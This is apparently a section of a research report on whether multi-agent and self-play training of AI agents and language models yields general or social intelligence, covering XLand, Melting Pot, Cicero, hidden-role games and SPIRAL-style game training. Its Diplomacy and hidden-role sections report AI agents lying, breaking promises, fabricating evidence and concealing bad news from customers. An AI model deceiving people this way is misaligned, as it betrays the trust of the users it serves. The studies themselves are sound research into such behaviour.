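
### Variety or other agents

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of their method to find out which ones mattered, measuring the score that an agent matched or exceeded in 90% of the test games. Using fixed training settings instead of an evolving population of agents reduced this score by about 20%, and also using a simpler network reduced it by about another 30%. Removing the filter, so that the agent trained on whatever tasks the generator produced, reduced the score by about 65%. Choosing suitable tasks mattered a lot, but the filter chose co-players along with worlds and goals. None of these comparisons removed the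 co-players, so how much the other agents contributed remains unknown.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, provides better evidence. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an expanded XLand in which objects can react with one another. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and leave a purple cube. The program can hide these rules, so the player has to find them by experiment, "like a toy version of experimental chemistry". The expanded version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

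During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next. During tests, the settings of its neural network stayed fixed, so it could improve at an unfamiliar task only by using its memory of what it had tried. AdA improved at hand-made tasks about as quickly as trained human players.

The version of AdA that matched people in this way had trained alone. DeepMind trained a separate version partly on cooperative tasks. So, at least within XLand, an agent didn't need to train with others to develop the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, an ability close to what this report means by general intelligence.

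AdA also got problems of the right difficulty without an opponent. A program estimated how far AdA fell short of the best possible score on each task, kept an archive of the tasks with the largest shortfalls, and trained AdA on those. Whenever a new task had a larger shortfall than the smallest in the archive, it replaced that task. Researchers have since tried automatically generating text games as tasks for language models.

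Generators reduce the work of designing environments, but they don't fully solve the "problem problem", because people still had to decide which objects, relations and reactions XLand would contain. Stooke and colleagues accept that an agent's learning is limited by what its environment can express and by its own network. A rival that can invent new strategies might keep producing problems for longer, although hide-and-seek suggests that the environment limits a rival too.

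On this evidence, variety and careful selection probably account for most of the generality. A direct test would be to train two agents on the same goals for the same number of steps, one with co-players and one without, then test both on unfamiliar solo and social tasks. The agent trained with co-players ought to do better on the social tasks, but the argument for multi-agent training requires it to do better on the solo tasks too.

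### From copies to strangers

Stooke and colleagues tested XLand's agents on a version of Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both lose much more. In XLand's version, each agent could cooperate or try to dominate the other. As training progressed, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but became more likely to dominate weaker versions from early in training.

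Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a clumsy partner because it takes two capable players. The result would look the same if the agents had learned to exploit weaker players. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often appears accidental, even though it occurs consistently. Either way, how an agent treated its equals did not reliably predict how it treated others.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. Melting Pot separates the game itself, including its map and rules, from the agents who play it, and calls the game a *substrate*. Researchers train a group of agents together on a substrate however they like. The test then puts some of those agents into the same substrate with a *background population* of agents they have never met. The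 agents being tested can't retrain, and only their rewards count towards the score.

One substrate, Clean Up, is a mixed-motive game about a shared orchard. Players earn rewards by eating apples. Waste builds up in a nearby river, and the apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning earns nothing and takes a player away from the apples, so each player does best if somebody else cleans, but everyone runs out of apples if nobody does.

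The best behaviour depends on the background agents. Some always clean, and an agent under test can earn the most among them by only eating. Others never clean, so the agents under test have to keep the river clear themselves. Others clean only when they see enough cleaning, and an agent that sets an example may get the whole group to work. An agent that has only learned to eat would score well among those that always clean, so a high score in one scenario isn't proof of cooperation. Testing the same agent with different kinds of background agents makes this limitation easier to detect.

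Leibo and colleagues built more than 80 such scenarios on problems such as sharing resources, dividing tasks and returning favours. They trained the background agents by reinforcement learning, which saved much of the work of designing tests by hand. When they tested agents trained with standard multi-agent methods, they found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed.

Agents trained only with each other did not reliably cooperate with strangers. A group that trains together can settle on a convention, such as who cleans and when, and its members never have to learn what to do when someone ignores it. KataGo had a similar weakness. It misjudged ring-shaped groups, and an opponent that made the same mistake could not expose it.

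Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 256 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive. A public contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used it in 2023. Several entries did better than the organisers' baseline agents, so the original results partly reflected the training methods of the time. But those baselines were known to cope badly with strangers, so beating them was a modest achievement.

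### Which strangers to test with

A score in Melting Pot depends on who is in the background population, and any measure of social intelligence has the same problem. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* that a lion may be very good at predicting what a zebra will do and much worse with other prey.

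José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and his colleagues were designing an intelligence test for any kind of agent, including people, animals and machines. On an early version, people usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs, possibly because the test contained few other agents and so hardly measured social intelligence. But measuring social intelligence posed a circular problem, because researchers can't know how difficult a social test is without knowing how intelligent the other participants are, and they need a test to find that out.

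Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed to escape from this circle by evolving the participants. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, set out the result, which they call the Darwin-Wallace distribution. In the first generation, chance selects both the environment and the agents, with a strong preference for simple ones. The probability of selecting an agent *π* is proportional to

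2^(−*K*(*π*)),

where *K*(*π*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the agent. An agent that needs 10 bits is therefore 32 times as likely to appear as one that needs 15.

The agents then interact for a while. An agent's chance of dying depends on the rewards it has earned, and new agents drawn from the previous generation's distribution replace those that die. A different environment may also replace the current one at random. The agents present after these changes define the distribution for the next generation, and the process repeats. Later generations should contain more capable agents and so be a harder test. An agent's social intelligence is then its ability to do well across many environments among agents of a given generation.

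This is an autocurriculum used for measurement. It also corrects a weakness of self-play in a single game, because the environment can change at any time and a specialist would soon do badly. Unfortunately, nobody can run it as written, because no program can calculate the shortest description of every possible agent, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the evolutionary process apparently intractable.

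Their experiment was a much smaller first step. Agents moved around nine connected cells, in which one special character left positive rewards and another left negative ones. Uncollected rewards halved in value at every step. The agents were three standard reinforcement learners and some simple programs, including one that moved at random and an "oracle" that was given the locations of the next positive rewards. Competing agents in the same cell split the reward, while cooperating agents pooled all their rewards. In a third arrangement, rival teams each pooled their own.

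Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later summarised the finding that adding other agents to a test of general intelligence affected how well the learners performed. They also concluded that adding agents was not enough to measure social intelligence, because success still depended on many other abilities. The experiment used ready-made learners and didn't evolve a population over generations, so it didn't test whether later generations would be more intelligent.

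### Cooperation without a contest

Recent work has also found that training on varied tasks helps agents cooperate with strangers. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents on an enormous range of generated cooperation problems, including kitchen layouts modelled on the video game Overcooked. Earlier methods had mostly trained agents on one task. Although these agents had practised with only one partner, they worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. The researchers suggest that agents that have to cooperate in many different places learn general norms, such as keeping out of a partner's way, instead of a routine that works only with one partner in one kitchen.

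*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in October, describes a more striking example of teamwork. The researchers placed four copies of Google's newest general-purpose model in a newly generated Minecraft world, told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and let them decide how to share the work. Each agent played by writing short programs and reading text about what had happened.

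Players have to complete a long series of steps to reach the dragon. They make tools, open a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, and collect ingredients there for the Eyes of Ender, which reveal and open the way to the dragon. Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour and another replied with a different plan. The agents soon settled into roles, with one gathering food and supplies, one looking for diamonds, one making tools and one preparing the portal.

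The agents also helped and corrected one another. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes. It and a teammate each told a third agent the exact location of the Eyes and when they would vanish, and the third agent recovered them two and a half minutes before that time. Another agent burned to death and, a second later, reported that it was bringing back twelve portions of blaze powder, one of the ingredients. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

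The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. By then, the players' use of the model would have cost about $520 at Google's introductory list price.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the result. They report a single run on Easy difficulty. The software gave the agents information about things a human player can't see, such as blocks hidden behind rock and the dragon's internal state. The model's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft, so the run did not test whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

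The run doesn't show that four agents were better than one, either. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes an earlier run in which a single agent, based mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, killed the dragon in under four hours on Normal difficulty. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, so the times are hard to compare, but its success shows that killing the dragon doesn't require a team.

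Faldor and colleagues don't say whether Gemini 4 Argon had any multi-agent training. If it had no competitive training, a model can learn to divide work, warn its partners and correct their mistakes without competing against other agents. Argon could have learned these habits from human writing and from general training in programming and following instructions. People would still have contributed by writing the text, but as teachers rather than rivals. That would fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis better than Sutskever's early hopes for self-play.

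The social problem in Minecraft was also easy. All four players were the same model, shared one goal, and were instructed to record lessons for the team and report honestly. None of them could gain by leaving the work to the others or lying about it. A harder test would reward only the agent that struck the final blow, or replace one of the four with a model from another company.

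## Diplomacy, poker and hidden-role games: learning to deceive

Unlike the Minecraft agents, which had nothing to gain by lying to one another, players of poker, Diplomacy and games with secret traitors often benefit from deception. Some supporters of multi-agent training hope that agents will learn to reason about other minds by deceiving others and recognizing when others are deceiving them.

That hope depends on three claims: that agents deceive when it benefits them, that they do so by working out what others believe, and that these skills are useful outside the game. There is good evidence that agents deceive when it benefits them, but little evidence that they reason about beliefs. Outside the training game, the benefits appear mostly in similar games.

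### Bluffing in three-card poker

Kuhn poker, Harold Kuhn's simple model of poker, uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can bet another chip or check (pass without betting). After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips after a call and one chip otherwise.

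Betting with the jack is a bluff, because the jack can't win if the opponent calls. Suppose the first player bets with the jack with probability *b* and with the king with probability *k*, and the second player holds the queen. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips from a jack and loses two to a king, so its average result is

2(*b* − *k*)/(*b* + *k*).

This equals −1 when *k* = 3*b*, or one bluff for every three bets with the king. If the first player bluffs more often than that, the second player should always call with the queen, and the bluffs lose money. If the first player bluffs less often, the second should always fold the queen, and extra bluffs would make money.

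The second player's calls follow from similar arithmetic. A first player who checks with the jack loses one chip. If it bluffs instead, it loses two chips to a king. Against a queen that calls with probability *c*, it gets (1 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 1 − 3*c*. The opponent is equally likely to have either card, so bluffing and checking do equally well when

½(−2) + ½(1 − 3*c*) = −1,

which gives *c* = 1/3. Working through the other decisions gives the full equilibrium, in which *b* can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

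| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability *b*; folds to a bet | Bets a third of the time after a check; folds to a bet |
| Queen | Checks; calls a bet with probability *b* + 1/3 | Checks after a check; calls a bet a third of the time |
| King | Bets with probability 3*b*; calls a bet | Always bets or calls |

The value of the game is easiest to calculate with *b* = 0. The first player then averages −1 with the jack against either card, 2/3 with the queen against the jack, −4/3 with the queen against the king, 4/3 with the king against the jack, and 1 with the king against the queen. Over the six equally likely deals, these add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game.

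The first player can do just as well without bluffing, but the second can't. If the second player never bets with the jack, the first can safely fold the queen to any bet and always bet with the king. Against best play, the second player then loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game instead of winning 1/18.

These calculations use only the payoffs and the chances of each card and action, not what either player thinks. A reinforcement learner can find the right bluffing rate by bluffing more when bluffs win chips and less when they lose them. The same approach works in much larger games. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker that people play seriously. To exploit an opponent who folds too often, a player needs to know only how often that opponent folds.

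*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs of its own, so bluffing counts even if the agent has none. This is sensible for assessing risk, but it means that a successful bluff can't show whether an agent reasons about minds.

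### How Cicero negotiated

Diplomacy seems to require more understanding of other people than poker does. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so allies are valuable, but players don't have to keep their promises.

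Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy against people in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why the team didn't rely on self-play alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average. In Diplomacy, an agent also has to do what potential allies expect. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly among several human players because it hadn't learned their norms. So even though self-play gives an agent opponents of its own skill, it can still teach the agent the wrong lessons about working with people.

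Simply imitating humans also had problems. The Decoder reports that Meta worried an agent trained this way would be gullible. For example, another player might get it to leave Paris just by saying they were glad it had agreed to go.

Cicero therefore combined imitation with planning. It predicted each player's moves by assuming that the player wanted to maximise

*u* − *λD*,

where *u* is the player's expected result and *D* measures how far the player's policy departs from what a human would probably do, given the board and the conversation. A large *λ* keeps the prediction close to ordinary human play, while a small one assumes the player is more calculating. Cicero then chose its own best moves in response to these predictions. It learned to estimate the value of a position through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

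Cicero wrote its messages with a language model that Meta had trained on almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games. The model received the plan's moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and wrote a message to match, such as a request for support in Bulgaria. Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message.

Bakhtin and colleagues took several steps to keep these messages honest. They modelled how messages relate to plans using exchanges in which an automatic lie detector had found no deception. In play, Cicero based each message on the moves it planned to make that turn. A filter then removed messages that made those moves seem less likely, although in a test it caught only 65% of the messages it should have removed. Another filter removed messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score, such as one warning an enemy of an attack. This encouraged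 Cicero to withhold its plans when revealing them would hurt its position.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they had recognised it as a machine.

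### Whether Cicero kept its word

Meta said Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park and colleagues examined the game records and concluded that both claims were false.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero didn't just change its mind, since it made the plan with Germany before the promise to England. In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

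Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Its design also allowed it to make an honest promise, replan after the next message and break the promise. Its statements about later turns were even less reliable, because it based them on a model of how humans play instead of its own planner. This may explain the promise to England. Meta's safeguards made individual messages more honest, but they didn't reward Cicero for keeping its promises.

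Park and colleagues call Cicero an "expert liar", citing a few striking examples that can't show how often it lied. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games in which people knew that at least one opponent was a bot. Cicero won 20 of them. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged commitments had really been broken, but the results give no sign that Cicero betrayed people more than they betrayed one another. Players nevertheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people.

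Cicero was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested moves that players had not already planned, they adopted 10.9% of them, compared with 21.1% when other people made the suggestions. Wongkamjan and colleagues then had copies of Cicero play one another with and without messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributed Cicero's success to its ability to find good moves and said it barely reacted to other players' messages (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024).

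Cicero had a limited way to represent what other players knew. If it planned an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves assuming the victim hadn't seen the messages between Cicero and the ally. Engineers built this into the planner, so it isn't evidence that competition taught Cicero to reason about beliefs. Cicero also predicted what the sender of a message would do, but didn't explicitly predict whether the message was a lie.

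### Learning to accuse

Hidden-role games make deception harder to avoid because a few players have secret roles that the others must discover. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a game modelled on Among Us. Four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter.

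A reward for winning is a poor measure of whether a particular message was useful. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose because the others voted for someone else. So Sarkar and colleagues had each surviving crewmate asked between messages whom it would vote for, and used the answers to train listening and speaking separately.

Crewmates learned to listen by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a crewmate assigns to the real imposter. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the resulting change in the sum of these probabilities across all living crewmates. Suppose three crewmates assign the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If a message raises them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum rises from 0.8 to 1.5 and the speaker's reward is 0.7. The imposter's reward for speaking had the opposite sign.

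The untrained language model won less than 20% of games. A model trained with both the listening training and the speaking reward won about twice as often as the same model trained mainly on winning and completing tasks. Most of this improvement came from the listening training. Without it, even a model that could already identify imposters soon lost that ability and voted at random.

The trained crewmates accused suspects by name and described what they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. They also made up evidence. A false clue that turned the others against the real imposter earned the same reward as a true one. The imposters learned to accuse innocent crewmates and copy the way crewmates talked. After several rounds in which each side trained against the other's earlier versions, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

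When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke, and then vote out the speaker. This much simpler strategy let them detect the deceiver without reasoning about it, and it is another private convention of the kind that Melting Pot exposes. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

Even the successful crewmates may not have modelled one another's beliefs. The training program measured how each message changed the listeners' votes, while the speaker only had to learn which messages tended to earn a reward. Listening taught agents to infer who the imposter was. Working out who another player thinks the imposter is takes a different skill, and the difference matters most when that player is wrong.

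### Newer hidden-role experiments

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded only wins in six games and got erratic results. In Werewolf, where villagers try to find the hidden werewolves, the agent's success rate peaked at about 88% but ended near 38%. In Avalon, only the Assassin, one of four roles tested, improved steadily. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying a particular opponent, so a win was clear evidence that the agent had read the game correctly.

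Direct rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct guesses about hidden roles, one small model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. They also trained agents to steer other players' votes towards an innocent person, and the gains were large for some models and very small for others. This is further evidence that models learn to mislead when they are rewarded for it in training, though the preprint is unfinished and includes an accuracy curve described as a placeholder.

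Persuasion without good judgement could make play worse. In a separate test without retraining, Zhang and colleagues instructed a model playing the villagers to plan how to influence the other players, and its win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, it won 34% of its games.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with a reward based mainly on winning. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. This may have given it a better starting point than Zhang and colleagues' agents had. It then practised three hidden-role games against a larger model, and its win rate on them rose from 57% after imitation to 81%. Its win rate on three hidden-role games it had never practised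 rose from 40% to 54%.

The transfer to unpractised games is probably real, but it is small and easy to lose. The 54% is optimistic because He and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on those games. A repeat of the same training ended at 38%, slightly below where it started. Ten more runs, with half as many practice games per training step, averaged 46% without this selection. Further training made the main model better at the games it practised but reduced its score on the others to 45%.

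Self-play, where the opponent is matched in skill, did worse than practice against the fixed, stronger model. The model trained by self-play reached 43% on games it hadn't practised, then broke down, producing text until it hit the length limit.

He and colleagues tested the model against an opponent it had never met. Its win rate rose from 41% to 57% on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, but stayed at 37.5% on the hidden side. Against the familiar opponent, its hidden-side win rate had risen from 52% to 74%, so the model had apparently learned to fool that particular opponent.

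The model also changed how it deceived. In hidden roles, it told fewer outright falsehoods but more often accused players it knew to be innocent. These accusations are safer because the game's public record can't disprove them. A model can learn this from winning and losing, just as a poker player can learn how often to bluff.

Some of the majority side's success came from copying. In one game of Werewolf, a villager with special information said that two players wanted the group to target Shirley. The other villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. They coordinated well without having to work out what anyone else believed.

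### Outside hidden-role games

He and colleagues also ranked their models on 17 social games. The models improved in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining games. Scores in bluffing games didn't change significantly, so practice at hiding an identity didn't make the models measurably better at other kinds of deception.

They then tested the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. After imitation training, the model lied outright in 47% of conversations. After the longest run of reinforcement learning, that fell to 31%, but the model wasn't significantly more truthful, because it more often evaded the question or concealed part of the answer. One test can't show whether this is a lasting habit, but it suggests that something about how the model deceived carried over from the games.

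None of these tests shows that the model got better at reasoning about beliefs. A suitable test would describe someone who holds a false belief and have the model predict what that person will do. In a 2026 study, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam trained small language models directly on such problems. The models improved on familiar versions but failed when the structure of the problem changed. If even direct practice produces such narrow skill, hidden-role games seem unlikely to teach small models a general understanding of other minds as a by-product.

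## Language models trained by playing text games against themselves

The models in the hidden-role experiments got somewhat better at similar games and at little else. Since 2025, several research groups have claimed that a language model that plays simpler games against itself, such as noughts and crosses or poker, also gets better at mathematics and science questions, even though its game training included none. If correct, these results would be the most direct evidence so far that skills learned in competition carry over to tasks outside games.

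### How SPIRAL trains a model

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a trading game. In the trading game, two players who value goods differently exchange wheat, wood, sheep, bricks and gold. A trade can benefit both players, but the one whose goods gain more value wins.

One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. At the end, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Nobody grades the reasoning or rewards individual moves.

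The result alone is a poor measure of how well a player did, because one seat is often better than the other. In noughts and crosses, for example, moving first is an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average, *b*, of the results for each seat in each game. When a player finishes with result *R*, the program first updates the average,

*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*,

and then calculates the player's advantage,

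*A* = *R* − *b*.

Training makes everything the player wrote in that game, including its reasoning, more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. The size of *A* determines the size of the change.

Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses has averaged 0.2 and the second −0.2. If the first player wins, its average rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, so its advantage is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and the second player's is −0.76. If the second player wins, its average rises to −0.14 and its advantage is 1.14, so the less expected win has a larger effect. A draw gives the first player −0.19 and the second 0.19, because a draw is better than the second player's average result.

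On average, subtracting *b* doesn't change the direction of the training updates. It only reduces their random variation from one batch of games to the next. But without the subtraction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing between 100 and 200 training steps, and it began to give bare answers such as "bet". Its average score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to erratic updates. With the subtraction, the model kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

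The collapse shows why training on games may not transfer to other tasks. A model can choose a move in a simple game without much written reasoning, and a reward for winning does not preserve the reasoning that would be useful elsewhere.

### Better scores in mathematics and science

The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters. "Base" means the model had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues trained it for about 25 hours on eight H100 chips, then tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad academic exam.

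Its average score over the eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger Qwen model had played against itself, reached 39.7%. Imitating roughly twice as many games made no difference. The averages hardly changed when the researchers repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, so luck probably doesn't explain the gain.

| Model | Before game training | After imitating games | After self-play |
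|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play helped every model, but the gains ranged from more than ten points to less than two. Base models, which had the most left to learn about answering questions properly, gained the most. Llama, which could already follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4.

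Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so adding the other two games gained only about a point. Adding just noughts and crosses to poker lowered the score to 41.3%. With so few games, the results don't show a steady benefit from variety.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a program checks each answer, is a more demanding comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained the same base model this way on a standard set of about 12,000 problems, it averaged 46.0% on the eight tests. Self-play on games came within 1.5 points of that without using any mathematics problems. Mathematics training followed by self-play reached 47.9%. This suggests that the games add something, but the researchers didn't report how much a second round of mathematics training would have added.

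To find out how poker could help with mathematics, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for common reasoning patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. One pattern was working through cases. In poker, a player holding the jack would compare the cost of folding with the cost of calling. In mathematics, the model would try *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on in an equation until it found values that worked. Late in training, this pattern appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Another, calculating expected values, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

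These similar percentages are consistent with transfer but don't establish it. Working through cases is common in the mathematical writing that language models learn from, so the habit may have come from there. The rise in test scores is better evidence of transfer.

The skills also carried over to unfamiliar games. On a five-by-five version of noughts and crosses, the self-play model won 27.3% of games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 17.8% for the model that had imitated games and 5.5% for the untrained one. In another game, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. The self-play model won 84.0% of these games, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues present this as strategic skill, but they didn't test whether the model also became more willing to mislead people outside games.

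### Why fixed opponents did worse

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Its average on the eight tests was 34.0% before any training. The average fell to 29.6% after training against Mistral Small 3 and to 33.4% after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but rose to 43.4% after self-play at the same game.

The model won none of its test games against Gemini after 16 training steps and 62.5% after 384, but what it learned did not help it with mathematics. The self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the model, but its results against an outside opponent are better evidence. Its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three training games rose from 18.2% to 47.1%.

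This comparison is good evidence that matched difficulty helps, but it doesn't settle whether self-play is always better. He and colleagues found the opposite in hidden-role games, but their model had first imitated winning games, so it could probably win often enough from the start to learn from the results. Qwen3-4B-Base had not. Training it to imitate winning games before it played Gemini would show how much of the difference comes from the early mismatch in skill.

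### Adding cooperation and a judge

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker but replaced the trading game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, and they give hints so that the team plays its cards in the right order. Each correctly played card earned both players a point, up to four.

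Players can score points throughout a game of Hanabi, so MARSHAL credits each turn with the points scored from then on, minus the average for that player's role. If a team plays three cards, a hint before the first one gets credit for all three points, and a hint after the second for only one.

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length and follow instructions. Working alone on seven tests, the model averaged 60.7% before playing the games and 62.8% after training on all three. A model trained with SPIRAL's method reached 63.8%, so adding a cooperative game didn't make the model better at reasoning alone.

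In their main test, Yuan and colleagues put the trained model into existing systems in which several agents debate a question or divide up the work, and its average score rose by 3.5 points. Models trained on competitive games did best in the debates, and the model trained on Hanabi did best in the cooperative system. Multi-agent training may therefore mainly teach a model to work with or against other agents, which is useful but much narrower than general intelligence.

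Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to make the skills more general by changing the reward. They were concerned that SPIRAL strengthens "King beats Queen" just as much as a useful method such as listing the possible cases and comparing their expected results, so long as both win. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games and replaced SPIRAL's advantage with

*A*′ = *Aφ* + 0.2*ψ*.

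The score *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. The score *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. If a win has an advantage of 0.76, the highest scores for both raise it to 0.96. The lowest scores reduce it to −0.2, so the model learns to avoid the reasoning even though it won.

Oddly, the formula penalizes a lost game more when the reasoning was general than when it applied only to that game. For example, when *ψ* is neutral, a loss with an advantage of −0.76 keeps its full penalty in the first case but has no effect in the second.

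Feng and colleagues also trained their own SPIRAL model using the official code. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1% |
| SPIRAL, as Feng and colleagues ran it | 37.5% |
| SPIRAL with the *φ* score | 40.8% |
| SPIRAL with both scores | 43.3% |

In this repetition, SPIRAL gained 4.4 points instead of the original 10.5. Feng and colleagues' runs used about 30 GPU-hours on two A100 chips, while the original used about 200 on faster chips, so less training may explain much of the difference. But the gap is large enough that the 10.5-point figure isn't a reliable estimate of what a new user of the method would get.

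More than half of Stratagem's gain came from GPT-4's judgements about which ways of winning were worth learning. This makes Stratagem weaker evidence for competition, because GPT-4 was more capable than the model being trained and had learned from human writing what good reasoning looks like. Its instructions also named mathematics and coding as the areas where the reasoning should be useful.

### GameSmith and the sources of the gain

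Noughts and crosses soon stops being a challenge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GAMESMITH* that the share of games ending in a draw rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% as models trained on SPIRAL's three games. Liu and colleagues also saw SPIRAL's gains begin to level off after extended training.

GameSmith tries to solve this by creating more games. GPT-5 writes the rules of a new board, betting or trading game, then fills in the missing parts of a program whose code for rewards and hidden information is fixed. A second model writes its own program from the same rules without seeing the first. If the two programs ever give different results in testing, the system rejects the game. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 new ones entered the collection. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board size and wording gave 336 playable versions. The draw rate on these stayed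 between about 3% and 15%.

Having so many games creates a new problem for SPIRAL's running average. The model may play a particular version only a few times, so the average can be badly out of date. Li and colleagues instead combine recent results with a prediction:

*b* = (*nr* + 4*m*)/(*n* + 4).

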